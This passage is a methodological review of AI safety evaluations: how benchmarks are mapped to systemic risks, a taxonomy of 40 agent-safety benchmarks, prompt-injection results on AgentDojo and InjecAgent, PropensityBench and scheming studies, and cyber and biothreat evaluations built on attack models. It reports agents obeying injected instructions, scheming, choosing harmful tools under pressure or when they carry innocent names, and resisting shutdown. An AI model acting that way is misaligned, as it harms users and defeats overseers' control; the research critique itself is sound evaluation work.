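The kappa values are weak evidence that the model labels rare categories correctly. If 100 of the 194,955 questions tested evasion of oversight, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.3 of them on average. The experts would probably see none, so they couldn't check whether the model recognises them. Agreement on common categories, such as bias, would determine nearly all of the score.

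Two or more experts independently labelled about 120 of the 597 questions and resolved their disagreements through discussion, but Prandi and colleagues don't report a kappa for the agreement between their original labels. Without it, readers can't tell whether the model's 0.75 for capabilities is close to what a second expert would have achieved.

Even so, labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main gap. If Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine out of ten CBRN questions, the true number would be about 170, which is still less than 0.1% of the collection. The same error rate would raise the number of cyber questions to about 310, or 0.16%.

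### How harmful manipulation reached 88%

The figures for the Code's four named risks are much less reliable. Since the Code doesn't link these risks to particular capabilities and propensities, Prandi and colleagues had to do so themselves. For harmful manipulation they added up all the labels for hallucination, discriminatory bias, manipulation, multiple modalities (such as images and sound) and misalignment:

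104,640 + 56,249 + 642 + 9,502 + 813 = 171,846

They divided the sum by 194,955 and reported 88.2% coverage. From this they concluded that the industry is "well-equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping". The table compares their figures with the category closest to each risk.

| Named risk | Labels counted | Reported coverage | Closest category | Share of all questions |
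|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Manipulate, persuade or deceive: 642 | 0.33% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | CBRN capabilities: 17 | 0.009% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Offensive cyber capabilities: 31 | 0.016% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Evade human oversight: 0 | 0% |

Manipulation still has the most questions if each question counts only toward its closest category, but 0.33% would be weak evidence that the industry is well equipped to measure it.

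The larger figure has three problems. First, it counts labels rather than questions, so a question labelled for both hallucination and bias counts twice. Also including "lack of performance reliability", which has 36,258 labels, would have raised coverage to 107%.

Second, many of the labels have little to do with manipulation. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong in MMLU may simply not know the answer, and Prandi and colleagues warn that MMLU tests hallucination only incidentally. They also describe the count for multiple modalities as highly misleading, because most of those questions only describe an image or diagram in words. The 88.2% includes the counts for both hallucination and multiple modalities.

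Third, the arithmetic doesn't match the reasoning behind it. The team argues that harmful manipulation arises mainly from a combination of convincing falsehoods, stereotypes and persuasive skill. But the sum gives full credit to a question that tests any one of them. For a question *q*, the rule is in effect:

hallucination(*q*) ∨ bias(*q*) ∨ manipulation(*q*) ∨ modalities(*q*) ∨ misalignment(*q*) → covers(*q*, harmful manipulation)

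where ∨ means "or". A rule that required several of these together would accept far fewer questions. It might be too strict, since separate tests can still provide evidence about parts of a risk, but it would be closer to the team's explanation of how the harm comes about.

Similar problems affect the smaller figures. Of the 844 labels for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment, and most of the questions given that label come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Without those 813, loss of control would have 31 labels. The same 813 also count towards manipulation.

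More than half of the CBRN total comes from a label that looks wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", and no question in the other five benchmarks. The exam also has 1,852 labels for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliability, which suggests that the model attached the same set of labels to most of the exam's questions. Prandi and colleagues instead take the harmful-use labels as a sign that the exam gives the subject high priority. The published total of the exam's propensity labels omits these labels and 15 for power-seeking.

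Overall kappa could be high despite this kind of mistake. The experts' sample included 30 questions from the exam, and about 22 of them would have had the harmful-use label if they followed the general pattern. The model would have given the full sample about 650 propensity labels. Its precision for propensities was 0.85, so roughly 100 of those labels were wrong, and all 22 harmful-use labels could have been among them. A separate score for each category would have made such an error much easier to find.

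The tables also contain smaller discrepancies. One table lists 104,640 labels for hallucination and another lists 106,680. The entries for multiple modalities add up to 10,002, but the printed total is 9,502. These differences don't affect the conclusions, but software could have caught them by recalculating every total from the individual labels.

### A more careful mapping

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted benchmarks under the same four risks. They used the MIT Repository to link each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the Code's risks. They then kept only the benchmarks they judged to provide the clearest evidence, which left 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 benchmarks. Readers can look up which benchmarks contribute to each score and change the mapping if they disagree with it.

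This is the closest of these projects to a test suite organised by shared risk lists, but its safety scores measure a model's propensity for harm rather than its dangerous capabilities. For instance, they measure whether a model agrees to help with propaganda. A model could score badly for readily agreeing to help with an attack, even if its help would be useless.

The team tested 18 models on several versions of each item. Four versions changed things like the wording or tone, and a fifth placed the request in a realistic work setting. The team gave each model two scores, one averaged over the versions and one based on the worst result for each item. The models ranked differently on the two scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had nearly equal average scores, 72.4 and 72.35, but their worst-result scores were 35.8 and 50.3.

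The worst-case score can reveal weaknesses that an average hides, but it is also more sensitive to random failures. A model that passes each version of an item 90% of the time, independently, would have an average score of 90. It would pass all five versions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score would be about 59.

Users can also choose how much a model's general capability affects its score. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight, both scores being out of 100, then

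score = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

Suppose model A has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60, while model B has 72 and 10. With *w* = 0, A leads 88 to 72. With *w* = 0.5, B leads about 80 to 59, because the formula treats a more capable model as more dangerous. Neither ranking is wrong, but they measure different things, so anyone who quotes a score also has to give the weight.

Emmerson and colleagues checked more of their procedure than Prandi and colleagues did. Two people graded the same responses with a kappa of 0.82, and the two models that served as judges agreed with them about as well. But only five of the 95 responses in the comparison concerned loss of control, so the perfect agreement on those five means little. A human reviewer also checked whether the rewritten items still tested the same harm, and accepted 83% overall but only half of the paraphrases about manipulation.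 If rewording a request can change what it tests, deciding which general benchmarks test manipulation will be even harder than judging paraphrases.

The paper doesn't report whether independent teams would link the same benchmarks to the same harms. It acknowledges that reasonable experts may disagree about these links, and some users may not notice how much the score depends on them. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it doesn't represent.

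Sorting benchmarks under the Code's categories exposed a real gap, since six well-known benchmarks contain almost nothing about weapons, hacking or autonomy. The 88.2% for manipulation, however, came from the rules for combining labels. Evaluators could make these rules easier to challenge by publishing the label for each question separately from the links between labels and risks. They could also grade each link, as AI Atlas Nexus does for links between terms in different lists. If they marked the link from "manipulate, persuade or deceive" to harmful manipulation as "direct" and the one from hallucination as "incidental", a reader could calculate both 0.33% and 88.2% and see why they differ.

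## A common coding scheme applied to 40 agent-safety benchmarks

Sorting questions by risk shows what a benchmark is about, but two tests of the same risk can differ in the tools they give a model, the pressure they put on it and what they count as a failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) records both risk and method for 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It also compares 12 models on four of the benchmarks and finds no evidence that the four rank models similarly. Its taxonomy has several dimensions but no rules connecting them.

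### Ten risks and six axes

The ten risk categories are misuse by the user, prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, misaligned goals, multi-agent risks, memory, environment, autonomy and control, privacy, and robustness. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys an attacker instead of the user. Nine benchmarks focus mainly on multi-agent risks and seven on memory. Seven touch on robustness, which includes behaving consistently when someone rewords a request, but none focuses mainly on it.

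The six axes describe how each benchmark tests an agent:

| Axis | Question | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | What pushes the agent towards harm? | Its surroundings 13, other agents 9, incentives 8, its own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| Realism | How real is the environment? | Sandboxed 34, containerised 4, live 1, imitated by a language model 1 |
| Powers | What can the agent use? | Fixed tools 26, open tools 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
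| Scoring | Who or what decides? | Fixed rules 28, a language model 7, a mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| Level of judgement | What counts as unsafe? | One action 16, a pattern 11, the outcome of a task 10, a disposition 3 |
| Link to usefulness | Does the test check that the agent still does its job? | No 24, separately 12, in a combined score 3, by testing for needless refusals 1 |

"Sandboxed" benchmarks isolate the agent and often give it artificial tools, while "containerised" ones let it use real tools inside a sealed-off system. The earlier disk-space test would be containerised, with open tools because the agent can run any command. The pressure on the agent would come from incentives, since deleting the backups is the quickest way to finish. A program could use a fixed rule to score a single action, deleting the backups, and separately record whether the agent freed 50 gigabytes.

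The last axis matters because an agent can be safe by doing nothing. In a small test of prompt injection in banking, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that neither Claude Fable 5 nor Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the attacker in any of 20 cases, so a benchmark that measured only safety would have given them the same score. But Gemini completed 60% of the users' tasks while under attack, and Fable 5 completed none.

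Combining the axes with the risk categories shows gaps that don't appear in a simple count. Multi-agent risks have more benchmarks than any other category, but all nine are sandboxed and give agents only fixed tools. These benchmarks can't show what a group of agents would do with unrestricted access to real software.

The axes explain the benchmarks' results less convincingly. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. They compare rates of 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety, which is containerised, with 23.9% in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools. But 23.9% was the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, and the two benchmarks use different tasks. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the same agent on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

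### How reliable are the codes?

The first author assigned the risk categories after reading each paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the completed matrix, which also covered five related resources such as datasets and defences. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of its 450 cells. Li and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, because the models saw the existing labels and may have anchored on them. Li and colleagues report no agreement figure for the six axes.

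Several codes look doubtful. For example, AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, is coded as containerised, but Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a widely used version, describes only one of its five suites as needing a container. NIST staff added the container when they extended the benchmark, and Li and colleagues excluded the tasks that need it from their runs. Recoding AgentDojo as sandboxed would reduce the number of containerised or live benchmarks from five to four.

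The scheme classifies RepliBench as a test of the agent's own tendencies, but it measures whether an agent *can* copy itself to other computers, which is a capability. Reclassifying it would leave five benchmarks of tendencies instead of six. The scoring axis also has an unclear boundary. AgentHarm is the only benchmark under "human-written rubrics", but GPT-5.4 did the grading in the comparison of 12 models.

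These corrections wouldn't change the overall pattern, since 34 or 35 of the 40 benchmarks would be sandboxed either way. They matter more for the small categories, where moving one benchmark can change a count by a fifth. A second coder who hasn't seen the first set of labels could show how many other codes are open to dispute.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

For the comparison, Li and colleagues used four benchmarks:

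- AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud. Each model attempted 50.
- AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads while working. The plan was 50 cases from each of five suites, though only five models completed the fifth suite.
- InjecAgent also tests prompt injection. Each model faced 50 cases with a strengthened attack, because the ordinary attack almost never worked on most models.
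- ODCV-Bench, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, gives agents a performance target that they can reach by breaking a rule. It has 40 scenarios in two versions.

The table shows five of the 12 models. Higher percentages are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
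| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 12 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

Kendall's W summarises how far several rankings agree. Each benchmark ranks the models from 1 (safest) to *n*, and each model's ranks are added up. If the benchmarks agree perfectly, the safest model has a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they don't agree, the totals bunch together. With *m* benchmarks, and *S* as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

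*W* = 12*S* ÷ [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

W runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Llama 4 Maverick didn't complete AgentHarm, so the calculation used 11 models, and the result was 0.10. The usual test converts this to a chi-square statistic:

χ² = *m*(*n* − 1)*W* = 4 × 10 × 0.10 = 4, with 10 degrees of freedom

This gives a p-value of about 0.94, which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time. W also determines the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

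(*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1) = (0.4 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.2

So the rankings agreed slightly less than chance would predict, since four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25. The formula above assumes no ties, but these rankings have many. With the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67, which is still no evidence of agreement.

### Different risks need not agree

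The rankings would contradict each other only if the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. A model can be good at refusing fraudulent requests and bad at noticing an attack hidden in an email. Li and colleagues describe the rankings as contradictory, but they also say the result is consistent with independent dimensions of safety. The disagreement is a problem for a buyer who wants one overall ranking, but each benchmark could still be a sound test of its own risk.

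InjecAgent also contributes almost nothing to W. Ten of the 12 models scored zero. Among the 11 models in the calculation, only Grok 4.20 scored differently from the rest, and its 2% is a single case out of 50. The zeros are also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for each extends to 7%.

AgentHarm doesn't clearly separate most models either. Excluding Grok, scores range from 4% to 20%, or two to ten cases out of 50, and even the intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap. Random error of this size would lower W even if the underlying rankings agreed.

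The six axes are supposed to help explain why rankings diverge, but four benchmarks are too few to test this. AgentDojo and InjecAgent differ on only two axes, yet the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between their published scores is about −0.25. For AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, which differ on all six, it is about +0.2. If anything, this is the opposite of the expected pattern, but there are so many ties that neither correlation is very informative.

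### One risk, scores of 0% and 100%

The more serious problem for comparability is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks belong to the same risk category. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same split. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. This does not explain why the same agents ignored every strengthened attack in InjecAgent.

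Other published results make 100% look implausible. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) measured attack success on AgentDojo at 0.7% for Claude Opus 5, 0.7% for GLM-5.3 and 1.5% for Kimi K3. Li and colleagues report 97% for both GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, which are only slightly older. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Even much older models had rates well below 100%, with Inspect Evals reporting 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o.

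None of those runs used Opus 4.6, but other tests of prompt injection did. In one set of tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on the model succeeded 9.5% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) gave the model live access to email and payments and planted malicious content in its stored files. The model then took the harmful action in 33% to 55% of cases.

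One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scores are inverted. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark in Inspect, a British government framework for AI evaluations, and calculated attack success as 1 minus the "security" score. Inspect Evals defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. If the score measures successful attacks, subtracting it from 1 would give a model that resisted every attack a 100% attack success rate.

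This error is suspected but not established. Li and colleagues point out that four of AgentDojo's suites rank the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but reversing every score would leave those correlations unchanged. The reversal also wouldn't explain everything, because Llama 4 Maverick would fall from 92% to 8% on AgentDojo, although it was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent.

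If the scores are reversed, the main conclusion changes. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would all score 0% on both prompt-injection benchmarks, and Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. W would rise to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), but much of that agreement would come from Grok. Without it, the other ten models would tie on InjecAgent, and W for the other three benchmarks would be about 0.48 (p ≈ 0.17).

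A small amount of formal structure could have prevented the ambiguity. If a shared format required every score to be labelled with the event it counts and whether a higher value is safer, software could convert between "attacks resisted" and "attacks that succeeded" without anyone interpreting the word "security".

### What the six axes leave out

Even correct scores from the same benchmark can differ for reasons that none of the axes record. The attacker's usual target in AgentDojo is a fixed action. *On Task, Off Track* replaced it with a wrong result closer to the user's own task, and attack success rose from 0.8% to 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.5% to 6.2% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol went from looking slightly safer than Kimi K3 to looking less safe, but all six codes would stay the same.

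The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

Researchers can also count the same attempts in different ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but produced 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours (35%) at least once. The first figure is more relevant to a typical attack, and the second to a determined attacker who can keep trying.

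### PropensityBench

Propensity is harder to compare because small details can change what a model chooses to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) organises a large suite around four domains: cybersecurity, self-proliferation (an AI copying or spreading itself), biosecurity and chemical security. It divides each domain into dangerous capabilities. The cybersecurity capabilities come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Those for biosecurity and chemical security are refined from an existing benchmark's categories, and those for self-proliferation come from a taxonomy written for the suite.

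Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool's description warns of its consequences. The agent tries the safe tool, which returns an error even when the agent uses it correctly, and then has to decide whether to switch to the harmful one. Because the tools simulate the dangerous capability, the test can measure a model's choice even if the model lacks that capability.

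Sehwag and colleagues combined each of the 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure: a shortage of time, a shortage of money, a shortage of other resources, the chance to gain power, a threat to the agent itself, and cues about evaluation. This produces 5,874 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79% under pressure, the highest of the models tested. The safe tool never works in these scenarios, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model would choose a dangerous tool in ordinary use. In the disk-space test, the agent can always free the space safely. The six axes don't record whether there is a safe way to complete the task, which someone comparing the two results would need to know.

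Careful coders could also easily disagree about how to classify PropensityBench and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues put PropensityBench under the agent's own tendencies, but it pressures the agent with deadlines and shortages. They put ODCV-Bench, which pressures the agent with performance targets, under incentives.

Sehwag and colleagues give the length of the list of capabilities as 50 in one place and 30 in another, possibly because only one figure groups the cybersecurity techniques. Any coverage figure for the list would depend on which count it used.

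### How finely to describe an environment

The clearest example of sensitivity comes from Hopman and colleagues' 2026 study of scheming. As Li and colleagues summarise it, removing one tool from the environment cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, while more oversight sometimes increased the rate, by up to 25%. Li and colleagues' coding scheme would give the environment the same six codes with or without the tool.

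The scheme gives identical codes to Hopman and colleagues' study, PropensityBench and a benchmark of whether models resist being shut down. All three test the agent's own tendencies in a sandbox with fixed tools, use fixed rules to judge a disposition, and measure only safety. The codes are good enough for finding similar studies, but matching codes don't establish that the studies' rates are comparable.

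Listing the tools would be an obvious improvement and would help clarify what the drop to 3% means. If the agent needed the missing tool to scheme, it may have been just as willing but had less opportunity, as when write protection stops the disk-space agent from deleting the backups. If the agent could still have schemed another way, the drop would be better evidence that the tool influenced its choice. An ontology with affordances could record which harmful actions remained possible in each version.

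PropensityBench shows that a tool's name can change a model's behavior even when the tool's function stays the same. Sehwag and colleagues renamed one tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" without changing its function or warnings. Across the benchmark, giving harmful tools innocent names raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. An ontology that classified tools only by function would treat the environments with the original and new names as identical.

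Instructions to the agent can have a similar effect. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo never succeeded under the default prompt. The logs showed that the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. From the default results alone, a reader could have mistaken this hesitation for resistance to attack. The researchers therefore told the model that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification, which made it less likely to do nothing.

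One way to define what an ontology would need is to say that two environments *e*₁ and *e*₂ are comparable for a model *m* if they match on every factor *f* that affects its behaviour:

comparable(*e*₁, *e*₂, *m*) ↔ ∀*f* [matters(*f*, *m*) → value(*f*, *e*₁) = value(*f*, *e*₂)]

Nobody knows all these factors in advance, and they differ between models. O4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most sensitive to tool names in PropensityBench, so a description that is detailed enough for one model may be too coarse for another. No fixed list of environment types can solve this.

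Evaluators could instead use broad categories to find related tests, and use the exact prompts, tool descriptions and software versions to compare results. The minimum reporting standard that Li and colleagues propose covers the agent's level of authority, the type of environment, confidence intervals and safeguards against biased judging, but it doesn't specifically include the tool list or its wording. Two laboratories could both follow it and still not learn why one found a rate of 59% and the other 3%.

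They could also measure sensitivity directly. An environment with ten tools has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tools, but testing the full set and then removing one tool at a time takes only 11 versions. With 20 runs of each version (220 in total), an effect as large as the one Hopman and colleagues found would be hard to miss, since scheming would occur in about 12 runs with the tool and probably none or one without it. This method would miss cases where either of two tools is enough on its own, because removing one would change nothing.

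*SchemeArena* (2026) also varies separate features of each scenario. It tests propensity by observing whether agents scheme unprompted, and capability by giving them guidance and checking whether they can carry it out. The language model GPT-4o simulates the tools' responses in every condition, which avoids differences caused by changes to a website or service. But simulation is less realistic. Human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found with simulated tools to be real risks.

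## Cyber and biological evaluations built on models of an attack

Li and colleagues classified benchmarks that others had written. Some evaluators in cybersecurity and biosecurity have instead started from a model of how an attack unfolds, then written or chosen tests to fit it. The resulting evaluations come closer than any other AI evaluations to following from a formal scheme.

### A catalogue of attackers' methods

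PropensityBench took its cybersecurity capabilities from ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE released in 2015. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as moving to another machine or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and a procedure is a real example of someone using it. Separate versions cover business systems, mobile devices and industrial control systems. One technique can serve several tactics, so ATT&CK is more than a simple hierarchy, but it doesn't specify which steps must come before others.

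In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) used ATT&CK to design 15 challenges. Each centres on one technique and requires the agent to find a hidden password. The business version of ATT&CK at the time had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The benchmark is meant to represent every tactic, but 15 challenges can cover at most 7.4% of the techniques. MITRE keeps revising the catalogue, and a 2025 version has 211 techniques, which would lower the maximum to 7.1%.

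It is also unclear whether the benchmark covers 13 or all 14 tactics. The table of challenges lists only 13, omitting resource development, which means preparing tools and other resources for an attack. However, the results label one challenge T1587, which is a resource development technique in ATT&CK, while the table lists the same challenge under defence evasion.

Anurin and colleagues count a model as capable of solving a challenge if it succeeds even once under any set-up they tried. This rule is reasonable for a dangerous capability, since an attacker can keep trying, but it makes the result depend on the number of attempts. They ran each combination of model and challenge between 10 and 228 times. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and is almost certain to pass at least once in 228.

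GPT-4o's completion rate was also 24.7 percentage points higher when the agent's commands were in XML than when they were in JSON. ATT&CK's categories describe what an attacker does, so they don't distinguish between these two versions of a test.

### Starting from real misuse

Google DeepMind used evidence about attackers to decide which parts of an attack to test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe four stages:

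1. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware.
2. They divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Incident data and expert estimates helped them find the bottlenecks, where an attacker needs the most time, skill or money.
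3. They chose 50 challenges that test skills needed at those bottlenecks. The challenges came from a private library owned by Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular.
4. They ran the challenges to estimate how far a model could reduce an attacker's costs.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. The published solve rates for four groups of skills also reveal how many challenges each group had. If each challenge belongs to one group, only one set of whole numbers fits the totals:

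| Skill | Solve rate | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that AI evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). This shows how a scheme can expose a gap in existing tests. The evidence that models are especially promising at evasion is weaker, because it includes only six solved challenges and the groups may differ in difficulty. The framework also seems to have a gap, because none of its four groups tests social engineering (manipulating people), even though phishing is the first type of attack on its list.

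The scores are out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available models solved every challenge in the study in under an hour each, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. Fairly skilled people using 2025 chatbots had failed some of those challenges.

### Coverage, difficulty and overlap

An evaluation doesn't always need to cover a whole attack model. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out Pattern Labs' advice, which is to start with the decision that the results will inform, then work out who might attack, what they would need from an AI model, and how much help would be dangerous. In their example, an official is worried about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure where they work. These insiders already know the target, so a test of outside reconnaissance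 would cover more of the attack model but be of little use to the official.

Gekker and colleagues consider it impractical for a suite to include every kind of software vulnerability. They recommend varying the vulnerabilities, settings and programming languages, and including tasks below the danger threshold so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. They also want tests to overlap. A second test of the same skill doesn't add coverage, but it makes evaluators less likely to miss the skill because a capable model failed one test for an incidental reason. If such a model failed any one test 20% of the time, it would fail all of three independent tests only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

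Difficulty can also distort comparisons between categories. *CritBench* (2026) maps 81 tasks on electrical substations to the industrial version of ATT&CK. Most of its easier tasks involve discovering and collecting information, while those involving evasion and physical impact are mostly harder. A model could therefore score lower on impact than on discovery only because the impact tasks are harder.

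The Pattern Labs guidance draws on practitioners' experience, and Gekker and colleagues say that experiments to validate it would be valuable. Nobody has yet shown that evaluation suites designed this way lead to better decisions.

### Whether analysts choose the same technique

Counting the techniques that tests cover only makes sense if different people would label the same test the same way. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled reports of real attacks. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled individual sentences, and their mean agreement (kappa) across 114 techniques was 0.68. For 43% of the techniques, agreement was below the study's threshold of 0.7. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 under a detailed protocol.

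Researchers can disagree about ATT&CK labels even when they are only checking existing ones. When two researchers did this in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), their kappa for whether the labels were correct was 0.67, even though the version they used gives partial credit for near agreement.

Agreement looks worse when people must also decide what to label. *AnnoCTR* (2024) compares the sets of techniques that two annotators found in nine reports, using the F1 score:

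F1 = 2 × techniques on both lists ÷ (length of first list + length of second list)

The average was 54%, so two people who each listed ten techniques would typically share about five. The second annotator had trained mainly in a different field, which may have lowered the score.

The two kinds of measure can differ widely, as an example from *CTI-HAL* (2025) shows. One annotator made 22 annotations of a report and the other made 19. By one method of matching them, 11 were in common and only eight of those agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.67, which the study calls "substantial", but it appears to cover only the 11 common annotations. Counting all 41, F1 would be 2 × 8 ÷ 41, or 39%.

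People who design a test around a technique should find the test easier to label, because they know which technique they meant to test. The conflicting labels in 3CB suggest that they can still make mistakes.

Agreement on the label isn't enough either. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, studied products that detect attacks on computers and found that two products could cover the same technique without covering the same real threats. Two AI benchmarks that each have one test for the same technique could differ in the same way.

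### From 117 tasks to 1,010 prompts

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, which so far covers only bacterial threats, goes further than the cyber schemes by deriving its questions from a hierarchy. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten experts revised a draft model of an attack, then listed the tasks an attacker would need or want to complete.

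| Level | Number | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 9 | Draft model and expert review |
| Elements | 27 | Draft model and expert review |
| Tasks | 117 | Expert proposals, with duplicates merged |
| Questions drafted | 2,991 | Seven experts and eight non-experts |
| Questions kept | 1,361 | Two rounds of review |

The categories include acquisition, production and operational security (avoiding discovery). At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote questions for each task, and five people wrote them for tasks where AI might help most. The non-experts' role was to write questions that an attacker without much training might ask.

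Reviewers removed questions that were unclear or that people could easily answer without AI. They merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, along with some that were too specific. They kept about 46% of the original questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts for AI models. The prompts came from a web-based generation process, existing benchmarks and red teaming, in which people act as adversaries. The researchers removed duplicates, checked whether each prompt could show a model giving more help than ordinary search tools, and kept 1,010.

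This procedure lets evaluators trace every prompt back to a task and add up results by task, element or category. If a new technology changes one task, they can revise only that task's prompts.

Ackerman and colleagues fairly call the result "in essence a proto-ontology". They record whether each task is essential, whether it depends on the type of bacterium, the attacker's aim or the chosen route, and whether it is technical or operational. A program could use those entries to select the essential tasks for one route. But the levels form a hierarchy, and the paper describes no rules linking one task to another. The researchers had rejected the term "biothreat chain" because real attempts can loop back or take different routes, but the hierarchy doesn't represent those loops either.

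### What happened in the pilot

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompts on an openly available model. Fifteen experts rated the model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user would be to accept them. The study judged the model's overall risk relatively low and similar across the nine categories.

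The pilot shows little about how closely the experts agreed. The paper gives no agreement figure, and for each answer the researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. If three experts rated an answer 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, only the 5 would remain. Discarding these outlying ratings changed the reported medians by less than 2%, but they are the best evidence of disagreement.

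Some of the results contradict each other. One measure counts an answer as worrying if it is dangerous, or if it is both accurate and complete. At the stricter threshold, 47.6% of all answers met this test, but the figures for the nine categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%, and an overall percentage can't be lower than the percentage in every category. These figures give the model a C overall and an F in each category. The number of answers is also unclear. The paper gives 942, but it also reports that the 124 answers above a risk threshold were 10.1% of the total, which implies about 1,230.

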